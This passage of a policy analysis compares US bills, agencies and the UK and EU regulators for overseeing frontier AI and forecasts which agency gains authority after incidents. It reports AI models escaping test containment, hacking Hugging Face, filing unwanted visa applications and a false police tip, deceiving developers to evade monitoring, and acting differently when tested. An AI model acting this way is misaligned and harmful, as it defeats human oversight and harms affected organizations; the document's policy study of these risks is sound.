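Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the testing to the Energy Department. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers above the same computing threshold to take part in a testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not bar models that perform badly, so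 a developer that cooperated could apparently release one that failed. It also has no appeal process and no deadline for finishing a test.

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computers for nuclear weapons work, according to a 2024 Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. The department's staff already know how to test dangerous technology without revealing the results to an enemy. That experience is more useful for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon than for testing whether the model deceives its developer.

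The 2024 bill would have given the Department of Energy $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*. Doing both jobs would have given the department a dual mandate like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would split the work between a new board and the NSA. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside NIST, would determine which capabilities are dangerous and recommend good practice, but it would not approve models. Its members would come from NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA, Treasury and outside government, including some experts from AI companies. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least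 21 days before release, but they would not have to follow the NSA's security advice.

Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so it would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained cheaply. But developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, as with the NSA's current designations. The Attorney General could seek fines of at least $100,000 a day from a company that withheld access, after giving it seven days to withdraw the model and comply.

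Another Senate proposal would let companies cooperate on AI security risks but would give no agency the job of testing. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 prints the proposal, an amendment to the annual defense bill by Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. Its definition of a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" includes AI that makes it much harder for people to monitor it or shut it down, such as through deception. Companies could exchange information about such risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they told the Attorney General first. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement made in bad faith.

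Rasser proposes a separate agency built around CAISI's staff. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, and could respond to an urgent threat with a 72-hour review and a temporary order. Depending on the problem, its remedies would range from a repair and closer monitoring to restricted access. Leaders with fixed, staggered terms would be harder for a President or a company to pressure than officials whom the Commerce Secretary can dismiss at any time.

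| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who can go to court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Federal and participating state attorneys general; developers, against final orders | Introduced in the House |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Not specified | Introduced in the Senate |
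| Warner bill | The NSA | Nobody, if the developer gives access | The Attorney General | Published without a bill number |
| Schiff-Banks amendment | Companies | Companies, by agreement | The Attorney General; private parties, over conduct outside the exemption | Filed in July and set aside for possible later action |
| Rasser's agency | The agency and accredited evaluators | The agency, temporarily | Courts could review its orders | Not a bill |

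None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as awaiting action by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also due to consider parts of it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows that, as of June 2026, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not advanced since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

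Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends in early January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills would face a President who opposed regulation as recently as September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects members of the new Congress to want heavier rules but thinks the threat of a veto gives them a reason to settle for lighter ones (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

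### What if the agency is late?

If the law requires models to be evaluated, someone has to decide what happens when the evaluator misses its deadline. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer release a model if CAISI had not finished in time. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. Khan objects that this review would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. That seems better, because a developer would still know the latest possible release date, and the agency could not block a product just by doing nothing.

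The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting developers release a model without waiting for an assessment. This makes delays less likely, but people could be using a model for months before a licensed assessor reported on it. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the center-left think tank Third Way, instead proposes that CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release. Khan notes that in June Anthropic also proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail tests. Both approaches would make a shortage of testers much more serious, because an overloaded agency would have to hold models back or approve them without enough evidence.

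CAISI has roughly 30 staff. Rasser argues that a 30-day review would add little delay because it could run alongside the developer's own tests. Rasser also thinks a 72-hour review is possible, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. A 72-hour review would have worked well in June, when the question was whether one technique got past Fable's safeguards, but it would work less well for a kind of deception nobody had seen before.

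Hiring more experts quickly would mean recruiting from the companies under review, and many recruits might later want to go back. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before officials can return to industry.

Writing the rules could also take years. The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines, which look optimistic because CISA still has not finished the cyber incident rule that Congress ordered in 2022. After Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take on a client, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if officials met every deadline, the first required assessment could come well over a year after the bill became law.

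### What the public would learn

The public would learn far more under the FRONTIER Act than it does from the NSA's classified tests. Developers would publish their safety plans, a report on each new model and edited versions of their auditors' and assessors' findings. The Commerce Department would write its rules through the usual public process, so outside researchers could object to weak rules before they took effect. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, testing would be classified and the developer would receive a formal report, with no requirement to publish it.

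Developers could remove trade secrets, security details, and "risk-prevention mechanisms" from what they publish. That last category is broad enough to include a safeguard that doesn't work. A developer would have to justify each removal, and the Under Secretary could get the full text. State and federal attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review removals from an assessor's report, but the public could not get the removed text through a freedom of information request.

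The bill would override similar rules that some states already have and stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing or reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

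This part of the bill would take effect immediately and has no expiry date, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. Khan warned about such a gap in OpenAI's proposal, because California's law is already in force. The FRONTIER Act might therefore reduce public information at first. The bill also bars only "new" obligations, and a state could argue that this exempts laws passed earlier, so a court would have to decide what the word means.

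### Reporting a model that deceives its developer

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, compared with 15 days in the June draft. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of the model. They also include a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

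Developers would have to report some alignment failures even if nobody was hurt. The July escapes from test environments would probably count as loss of control. OpenAI's proposal covers incidents "involving deployed models", so it might not have covered the escapes. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of those models' risks, normally every three months.

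The bill does not define loss of control, so companies and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether it includes an agent that deletes the wrong file. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. A regulator would need a narrower definition, covering cases such as a model that continues after an order to stop or gains access that nobody gave it.

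The rule on deception sensibly leaves out evaluations designed to provoke it. Otherwise, a company that tested its models carefully would have to file far more reports than one that didn't. But a developer only has to report what it knows, so the law could still reward companies for not looking for deception. It could also encourage a developer to train away the visible signs of deception without changing what causes it. Both would reduce the number of reports, which an official might mistake for progress. Licensed assessors could look for hidden failures at the largest companies, but smaller frontier developers would not need to have an assessor.

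Reports would also reach few people who could use them. The Under Secretary would keep them confidential, share them with state attorneys general who had asked to receive them, and give Congress anonymous totals from 2028. The developer would not have to warn the organization whose system its model had entered. Under Warner's bill, reporting would be voluntary, but NIST would publish an anonymous database of incidents and identify whether the AI system, its deployment, or misuse caused each one. Other developers could learn from the database, although companies might leave out their worst cases. Requiring reports, as the FRONTIER Act does, and publishing them in the form Warner proposes would be better than either bill alone.

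Fear of punishment could also lead companies to hide incidents. The FRONTIER Act does not fine a company simply because a model deceived it, but a report could show that a large developer had broken its own safety plan, and the fine for that is up to $1 million a day. The bill does not offer developers anything like the partial protection from penalties that pilots get when they report their mistakes. It also leaves out the whistleblower protections in the June draft. An employee could tell the Under Secretary about a concealed incident, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee.

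## Does the owner matter more than money, staff and the White House?

Which agency takes charge would affect who hears about an AI incident first and how much the public learns. It would matter less for the biggest decisions, judging by June 2026, when people close to the President made them and the government's own testers had little say. Britain's testing institute has no more legal power over developers than the American one, but it has more money, more staff and better connections. The European Union's regulator has strong legal powers, but by late November 2026 it had used them mainly to ask questions.

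### One incident under three owners

Suppose a company is testing whether a new model can hack a simulated network. The model finds a way onto the internet, breaks into another organization's server and copies some passwords. The company discovers this a week later while reading its logs. OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing similar incidents in July 2026.

In the table, "in force" means existing orders and current practice, "bill" means the text of the FRONTIER Act, and "inference" means a prediction based on how each agency works now.

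| Question | Defense, through the NSA | Commerce, through CAISSI | A regulator under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told, and when? | In force: nobody, under the June order | In force: nobody, under the voluntary testing agreements | Bill: an Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours of the company having good reason to believe it happened |
| What test follows? | Inference: a classified test of hacking ability and a search for tampering | Inference: an attempt to repeat the escape and count how often it happens, if the company agrees | Bill: the Under Secretary can order a new outside assessment of the largest developers |
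| Who reads the result? | In force: the reviewing offices, and the company if officials think it appropriate | Inference: CAISSI, the company and the White House | Bill: the Under Secretary and the company, at the same time |
| What does the public learn? | In force: nothing official from the cyber tests | In force: nothing official, while the halt on reports about American models lasts | Bill: an edited version of the assessment, but not the incident report |
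| What is the fault called? | Inference: a security breach | Inference: a failed safeguard | Bill: a "critical safety incident", if the escape counts as loss of control |

How officials classify the fault affects how they try to fix it. Officials who see a security breach will want the test better isolated, while those who see a failed safeguard will want a better filter and a lower failure rate. An assessor under the bill would ask whether the company's safety plan was good enough. All of these could help, but the company might complete any of them without finding out why the model left the test.

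In October 2026, a real case went to a different group. Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them and said the model had not hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said another submission from an Anthropic model was a false tip about a murder.

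Anthropic also reported to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders then announced that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this duty "not optional". They cited no law and set no penalty. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority and that none of its four leaders comes from Commerce.

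The Force went further than the FRONTIER Act would in telling Anthropic to inform the affected organizations and the public. The company published a report that Friday, but it gave few details about the government agencies involved. The bill would have been stricter about timing. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so the bill's 72-hour deadline would have brought the news several days earlier, if an unwanted visa application counts as a critical safety incident.

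### Who decided in June

Before the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department had both the testers and the legal power to stop a release. No other agency came closer to being in charge of frontier AI, but Commerce did not really control the decision to impose those restrictions. Transformer attributes the decision to a competition for influence over the President among David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently less important. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

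Seven officials reportedly joined the White House's first discussion of its response to Mythos. Four worked in the White House and one ran the Treasury. The two from Commerce were Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. CAISI's director was not included, but held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

Administration officials defended the division of work to Gold, saying that the National Cyber Director, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon should all help oversee a technology that affects so many industries. This is reasonable, because the Treasury knows what would happen if an AI agent attacked a bank and the Pentagon knows what would help an enemy build a weapon. Some tests also need more than one agency. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of checking whether a model contains classified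 information and might leak it. Testers would need to know both the secrets and how to extract them.

But sharing the work does not settle who decides when the agencies disagree. The plan to move CAISSI officials to the White House, relayed by Reuters, suggests the administration also saw a need for someone to take charge.

Ownership still mattered in the June decisions, because the White House needed Commerce's export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models, and those controls ended up cutting off American customers too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same advisers could have pressed for a suspension, but the Commerce Secretary would have had to describe the danger in writing and notify Congress.

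Presidential advisers also have time for only a few cases. They stepped in over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, which were famous products from powerful companies. A tester who notices that a model behaves slightly differently when its input looks like a test will probably tell a supervisor, and the news won't reach Wiles. The agency in charge decides whether that observation becomes a public report, a classified memo or nothing. Many alignment problems are likely to first appear this way, so the choice of agency may matter more for them than it did for the high-profile decisions in June.

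### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a useful comparison because it resembles CAISSI on paper. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry that, like Commerce, promotes the technology industry. Like CAISSI, the institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISSI. Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that total, and ABC News puts it at about eight times the annual $10 million, which implies a budget of between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISSI's staff of roughly 30.

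A larger staff can spend longer on each model, which probably helps explain why developers have credited UK AISI with more findings than CAISI. The credits are an imperfect measure because developers choose which findings to mention, and CAISI may have reported others privately. But UK AISI also seems to have more influence within its own government than CAISI does. Transformer reports that UK AISI's work informs regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend their networks.

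The institute has ties to both the prime minister's office and the intelligence services. In the summer of 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Britain brought intelligence expertise into a civilian institute that still publishes much of its work, rather than choosing between a spy agency and a civilian tester.

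That openness may be easier for Britain. American companies build most frontier models, so a British report on a dangerous flaw usually embarrasses foreign companies. An American report could hurt companies that the Commerce Department exists to help. Giving CAISI the British institute's budget and staff would not remove that conflict of interest.

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million, more than UK AISI appears to have. When the House Science Committee took up its own bill in June, a House rule limited the amount to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expects that sum to let the center do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Extra money could pay for more tests, but it would not have prevented the June halt to public reports.

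The lack of a permanent director has also weakened the American center, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask about the vacancy. A policy expert close to the administration's discussions told Gold that a new director would need technical knowledge, political skill and enough of a reputation to attract good staff.

Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "safety" with "security". He said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American center's name four months later. The British institute kept working on alignment, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. A security agency can therefore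 take alignment seriously if its leaders are willing to pay for the research, although the name does not require them to.

### Europe's regulator

The European Union has already given one body, the AI Office, the kind of legal powers that Congress is debating. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of those risks.

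The rules for developers began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are available if those discussions are not enough.

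The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most capable models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

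OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the requests.

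*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is much closer to alignment than the hacking tests in Trump's June order, and the Commission could ask it because its law covers a wider range of risks.

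The law may still not cover the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers say this puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but by that legislators meant planned trials, not accidental escapes. The answer may also depend on whether the company had already released the model it was testing.

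OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The company may have wanted to stay on good terms with a regulator that would soon be able to fine it. If so, a regulator's legal powers can lead companies to share information even when it is unclear whether the law requires them to. The American government had no comparable reporting process in July.

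The AI Office also has staffing problems. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The safety team is larger than CAISSI. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

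Without enough experts, the office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

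The White House can put pressure on this regulator too, although it has no authority over it. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission could expect a similar reaction if it recalled an American model. In late November it was still gathering information about the break-ins. Fear of Trump may be one reason it had gone no further, but the AI Office had also held its enforcement powers for less than four months.

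## Which agency is likeliest to take over after the next serious incident?

A defense or intelligence agency would probably gain the most authority after a large cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The Commerce Department has its best chance of taking charge if a developer loses control of a model, because the most detailed bill in Congress would put a Commerce official in charge. No single agency is likely to take over all of frontier AI within a year of any of these events. The President can give the Super Intelligence Force new duties without Congress, but Congress would need the President's agreement, or enough votes to override a veto, to create anything permanent.

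Few experts have published forecasts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until a frightening incident creates "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI", the Commerce testing center now called CAISSI. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a turf war (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Both could be right, since a bigger budget would give agencies more reason to fight over the center.

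| Incident | Who responds in the first days | Who would probably gain lasting responsibility | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-enabled cyberattack | FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies | The NSA: likely | Cyber Command, after the 2008 infection of military networks |
| AI-assisted biological attack | HHS and the FBI | HHS for the disease: very likely. Commerce for testing models: somewhat likely | The anthrax letters |
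| Loss of control inside a laboratory | The developer, then the Super Intelligence Force | Commerce: about even if people die, unlikely otherwise | The 2014 and 2015 laboratory accidents |
| Theft of weights by a foreign state | FBI and the intelligence agencies | Defense or intelligence, for security: very likely | The 1946 spy scare |
| Widespread harm to consumers or children | State attorneys general and the FTC | The FTC and the states: likely | TSA, after the Colonial Pipeline attack |

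### A large AI-enabled cyberattack

If attackers used AI agents to shut down hospitals and payment systems in several states, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies would take the roles that Obama's 2016 directive gave them, as they would in a similar attack without AI. If the attackers had used an American model, Commerce could also try to restrict it within hours, as it did in June.

The NSA would be in a strong position after a serious incident. It already designates covered frontier models, and it has largely avoided staff cuts like CISA's. Officials would probably describe the model involved as a weapon, and the President could enlarge the NSA's role by amending the June order. The same advantages helped the agency after the 2008 infection, when Gates put its director in charge of Cyber Command.

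CISA would have a better claim if most of the victims were civilian, but it has been losing influence. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found the agency missing from public discussions of the Force's work. Experts warned that without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reported that the Force discussed on November 12 how to get those companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. In 2022, Congress gave CISA the job of collecting cyberattack reports, but the agency still hasn't finished its rule, so another body could take over that job.

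### The proposal to put CISA in the lead

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed making AI the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA managing its cyber threats. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argued that one attack could spread through several industries because so many depend on a handful of models.

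Maksimov told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. Companies in a designated sector can get federal help, often free, including security software, threat intelligence and support during an incident. Hayden expects frontier models to be covered eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. CISA already leads that sector, so it could gain the role without a dispute over creating a new one.

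A sector lead mostly advises and assists. It could help OpenAI guard against theft, but designation alone would not let it require a test or delay a release. The proposal also lists "evaluation and alignment systems" among the things that need protection, so CISA would help protect the tools developers use to check a model's behavior, but developers would still be responsible for the checking itself.

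A President could designate the sector without a new law, and a large attack would make designation fairly likely. CISA is less likely to lead the sector, with perhaps slightly less than an even chance, because Commerce and Treasury have been more prominent on AI under Trump and the White House has shown little interest in CISA.

### An AI-assisted biological attack

If someone used AI to cause an outbreak, doctors would probably notice the disease before anyone suspected that a model was involved. Under federal emergency plans, HHS leads the medical and public health response, and the FBI investigates if the outbreak looks deliberate. Investigators might not learn that AI had helped until they searched a suspect's computer or obtained records from a developer. By then, the two agencies would have been running the response for weeks.

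HHS would very likely keep responsibility for the disease, as it kept the select agent program after the anthrax letters. The drug stockpile moved to Homeland Security, but Congress soon returned it to HHS.

It is harder to predict which agency would take responsibility for the model. The Commerce Department's center has drafted guidance on measuring how much a model helps with harmful tasks, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would assign testing to the Energy Department. The NSA has a weaker claim than it would after a cyberattack, because the June order designates models only for their hacking abilities.

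Commerce seems somewhat more likely than Energy to get the work, since it already has testing agreements with the main developers. That could change if Commerce's center had tested the model involved and missed the danger. An incident that killed many people would also give Congress a strong reason to require testing, even over White House objections. The anthrax letters killed five people, so they are a poor guide to what Congress would do after an attack that killed thousands.

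### Loss of control inside a laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was an early test of how the government would respond. The White House was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Two weeks later, lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while officials worked with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

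The developer's staff would again respond first, because they have the logs and can shut the model down. Constantin reported that companies disclosed many of this year's escapes weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them. The Force now expects companies to tell it immediately. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute with Anthropic, is building the Force's reporting system. If that system works, a Defense Department official will have the incident records and regular contact with the companies before Congress decides who should have them.

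Prosecutors might struggle to take over. The main federal hacking law requires proof that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agent to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue such a charge under the current law. But Elimu Kajunju, a private attorney, thinks that after several similar incidents, companies can no longer plead ignorance. Others interviewed suggested that the FTC could treat these hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The Justice Department has at least prepared for a role by creating its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil AI cases and act as the department's main link to the Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

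Most of the blame in July fell on OpenAI. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by the company's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). No agency had been responsible for preventing the escape, so there was none for Congress to punish by taking away some of its work.

Congress had a bill ready, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to it and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), but the bill was still waiting for committee action that month. After another escape like July's, Michael's reporting system would probably grow in importance again, and Congress would probably again pass no new law. If an escaped model killed people, or its developer could not stop it, Commerce would have about an even chance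 of getting the bill's powers.

The laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015 also suggest that little would change. CDC kept regulating pathogens even though some of the accidents happened in its own labs. Nobody died, which made it easier to leave the existing agencies in charge.

However, if a model in testing broke into the Treasury, officials might treat the event as a cyberattack rather than a laboratory accident. That would favor the NSA, even though the underlying fault was a model doing something its developer had not intended. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former officials and security experts who say that old computers, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let a model into government networks.

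### Theft of a model's weights

The FBI would investigate a foreign theft of model weights as espionage, while the NSA and other intelligence agencies tried to learn who had the weights and how they planned to use them. Commerce could restrict exports to the organizations involved, and the Treasury could impose sanctions. None of these agencies could reliably get the model back, because a thief can make any number of copies.

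Defense and intelligence agencies would very likely gain more control over developers' security. They already deal with espionage, and in a June memorandum Trump directed national security agencies to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The President could expand that work without Congress. Officials might require background checks for laboratory staff or limit which foreign researchers could work with model weights.

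Two precedents suggest different outcomes for the rest of the government's AI work. After the 1946 spy scare, Congress tightened atomic secrecy but still chose a civilian commission. After the 2015 theft of personnel records, background investigations eventually moved to the Defense Department. The 1946 case is more like frontier AI, because the Defense Department was already the main customer for background investigations but is only one of many users of frontier AI. Commerce would probably keep testing models, under much stricter secrecy.

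### Harm to consumers or children

A chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, or encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, might do its damage over many months, and the crisis might have no clear start. Families would sue, state attorneys general would investigate, and the FTC could bring a case or demand records from the company.

The FTC and the states would probably keep this work. They already have the legal powers to begin, much as TSA could order new pipeline protections within weeks of the Colonial attack. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and even the FRONTIER Act would let states continue protecting children.

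This kind of harm is unlikely to change who tests frontier models for weapons or loss-of-control risks. Officials would more likely treat it as a case of a defective product or a broken promise to customers. They might require warnings and age checks without asking why the model learned to behave that way.

### Transfer or another coordinator?

The precedents differ most in whether responsibility moved to another agency or the government only added an official to coordinate the work. The September 11 attacks eventually led to a new Department of Homeland Security, while around the time of the SolarWinds attack Congress only added a coordinator, the National Cyber Director. The outcome depends partly on the scale of the disaster and partly on whether there is a distinct service to move, as there was with airport screening and background investigations.

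CAISSI is small enough to move easily, and the reported plan to bring three of its officials to the White House would itself be a small transfer. But Commerce would keep its export controls if CAISSI's testers moved, so their new agency could find that a model is dangerous and still need Commerce to restrict it.

The White House currently prefers coordination. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the Force is focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. According to a White House account relayed by Stan, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Bush also began with a coordinator in 2001, then accepted a department eight months later as a rival bill gained support in Congress. Trump could face similar pressure in 2027, after Democrats take control of Congress.

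Two influential senators have asked for something between a coordinator and a single owner. On October 13, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. They said companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, the senators want CAISSI to have enough money and expertise to write standards quickly. They also want CAISSI, the Energy Department and its laboratories to test models independently, alongside qualified outside testers.

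Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and is in line to chair it in January. Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, so support for civilian testing extends beyond the committee that oversees Commerce. But the senators' letter to the White House did not ask it to choose one lead agency.

The Force could also leave much of the work to industry. Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former AI chief, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others. Nuclear companies set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, but the NRC could still shut down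 a plant. A similar body for AI, without a regulator to back it up, would be hard to defend after a deadly incident.

### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | Expiry of stopgap funding, the Defense Production Act and the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information | A lapse could slow warnings between companies and remove some emergency powers |
| December 2026 | Final work on the annual defense bill | It could give agencies new duties without a separate AI law |
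| Early January 2027 | The new Congress begins | Pending AI bills expire, and Democrats take over the committees |
| February 1 or 12, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | It could recommend a lead agency or self-regulation |
| No date set | Court rulings on Anthropic's designation and on the June export controls | They could limit what Defense and Commerce can do without Congress |

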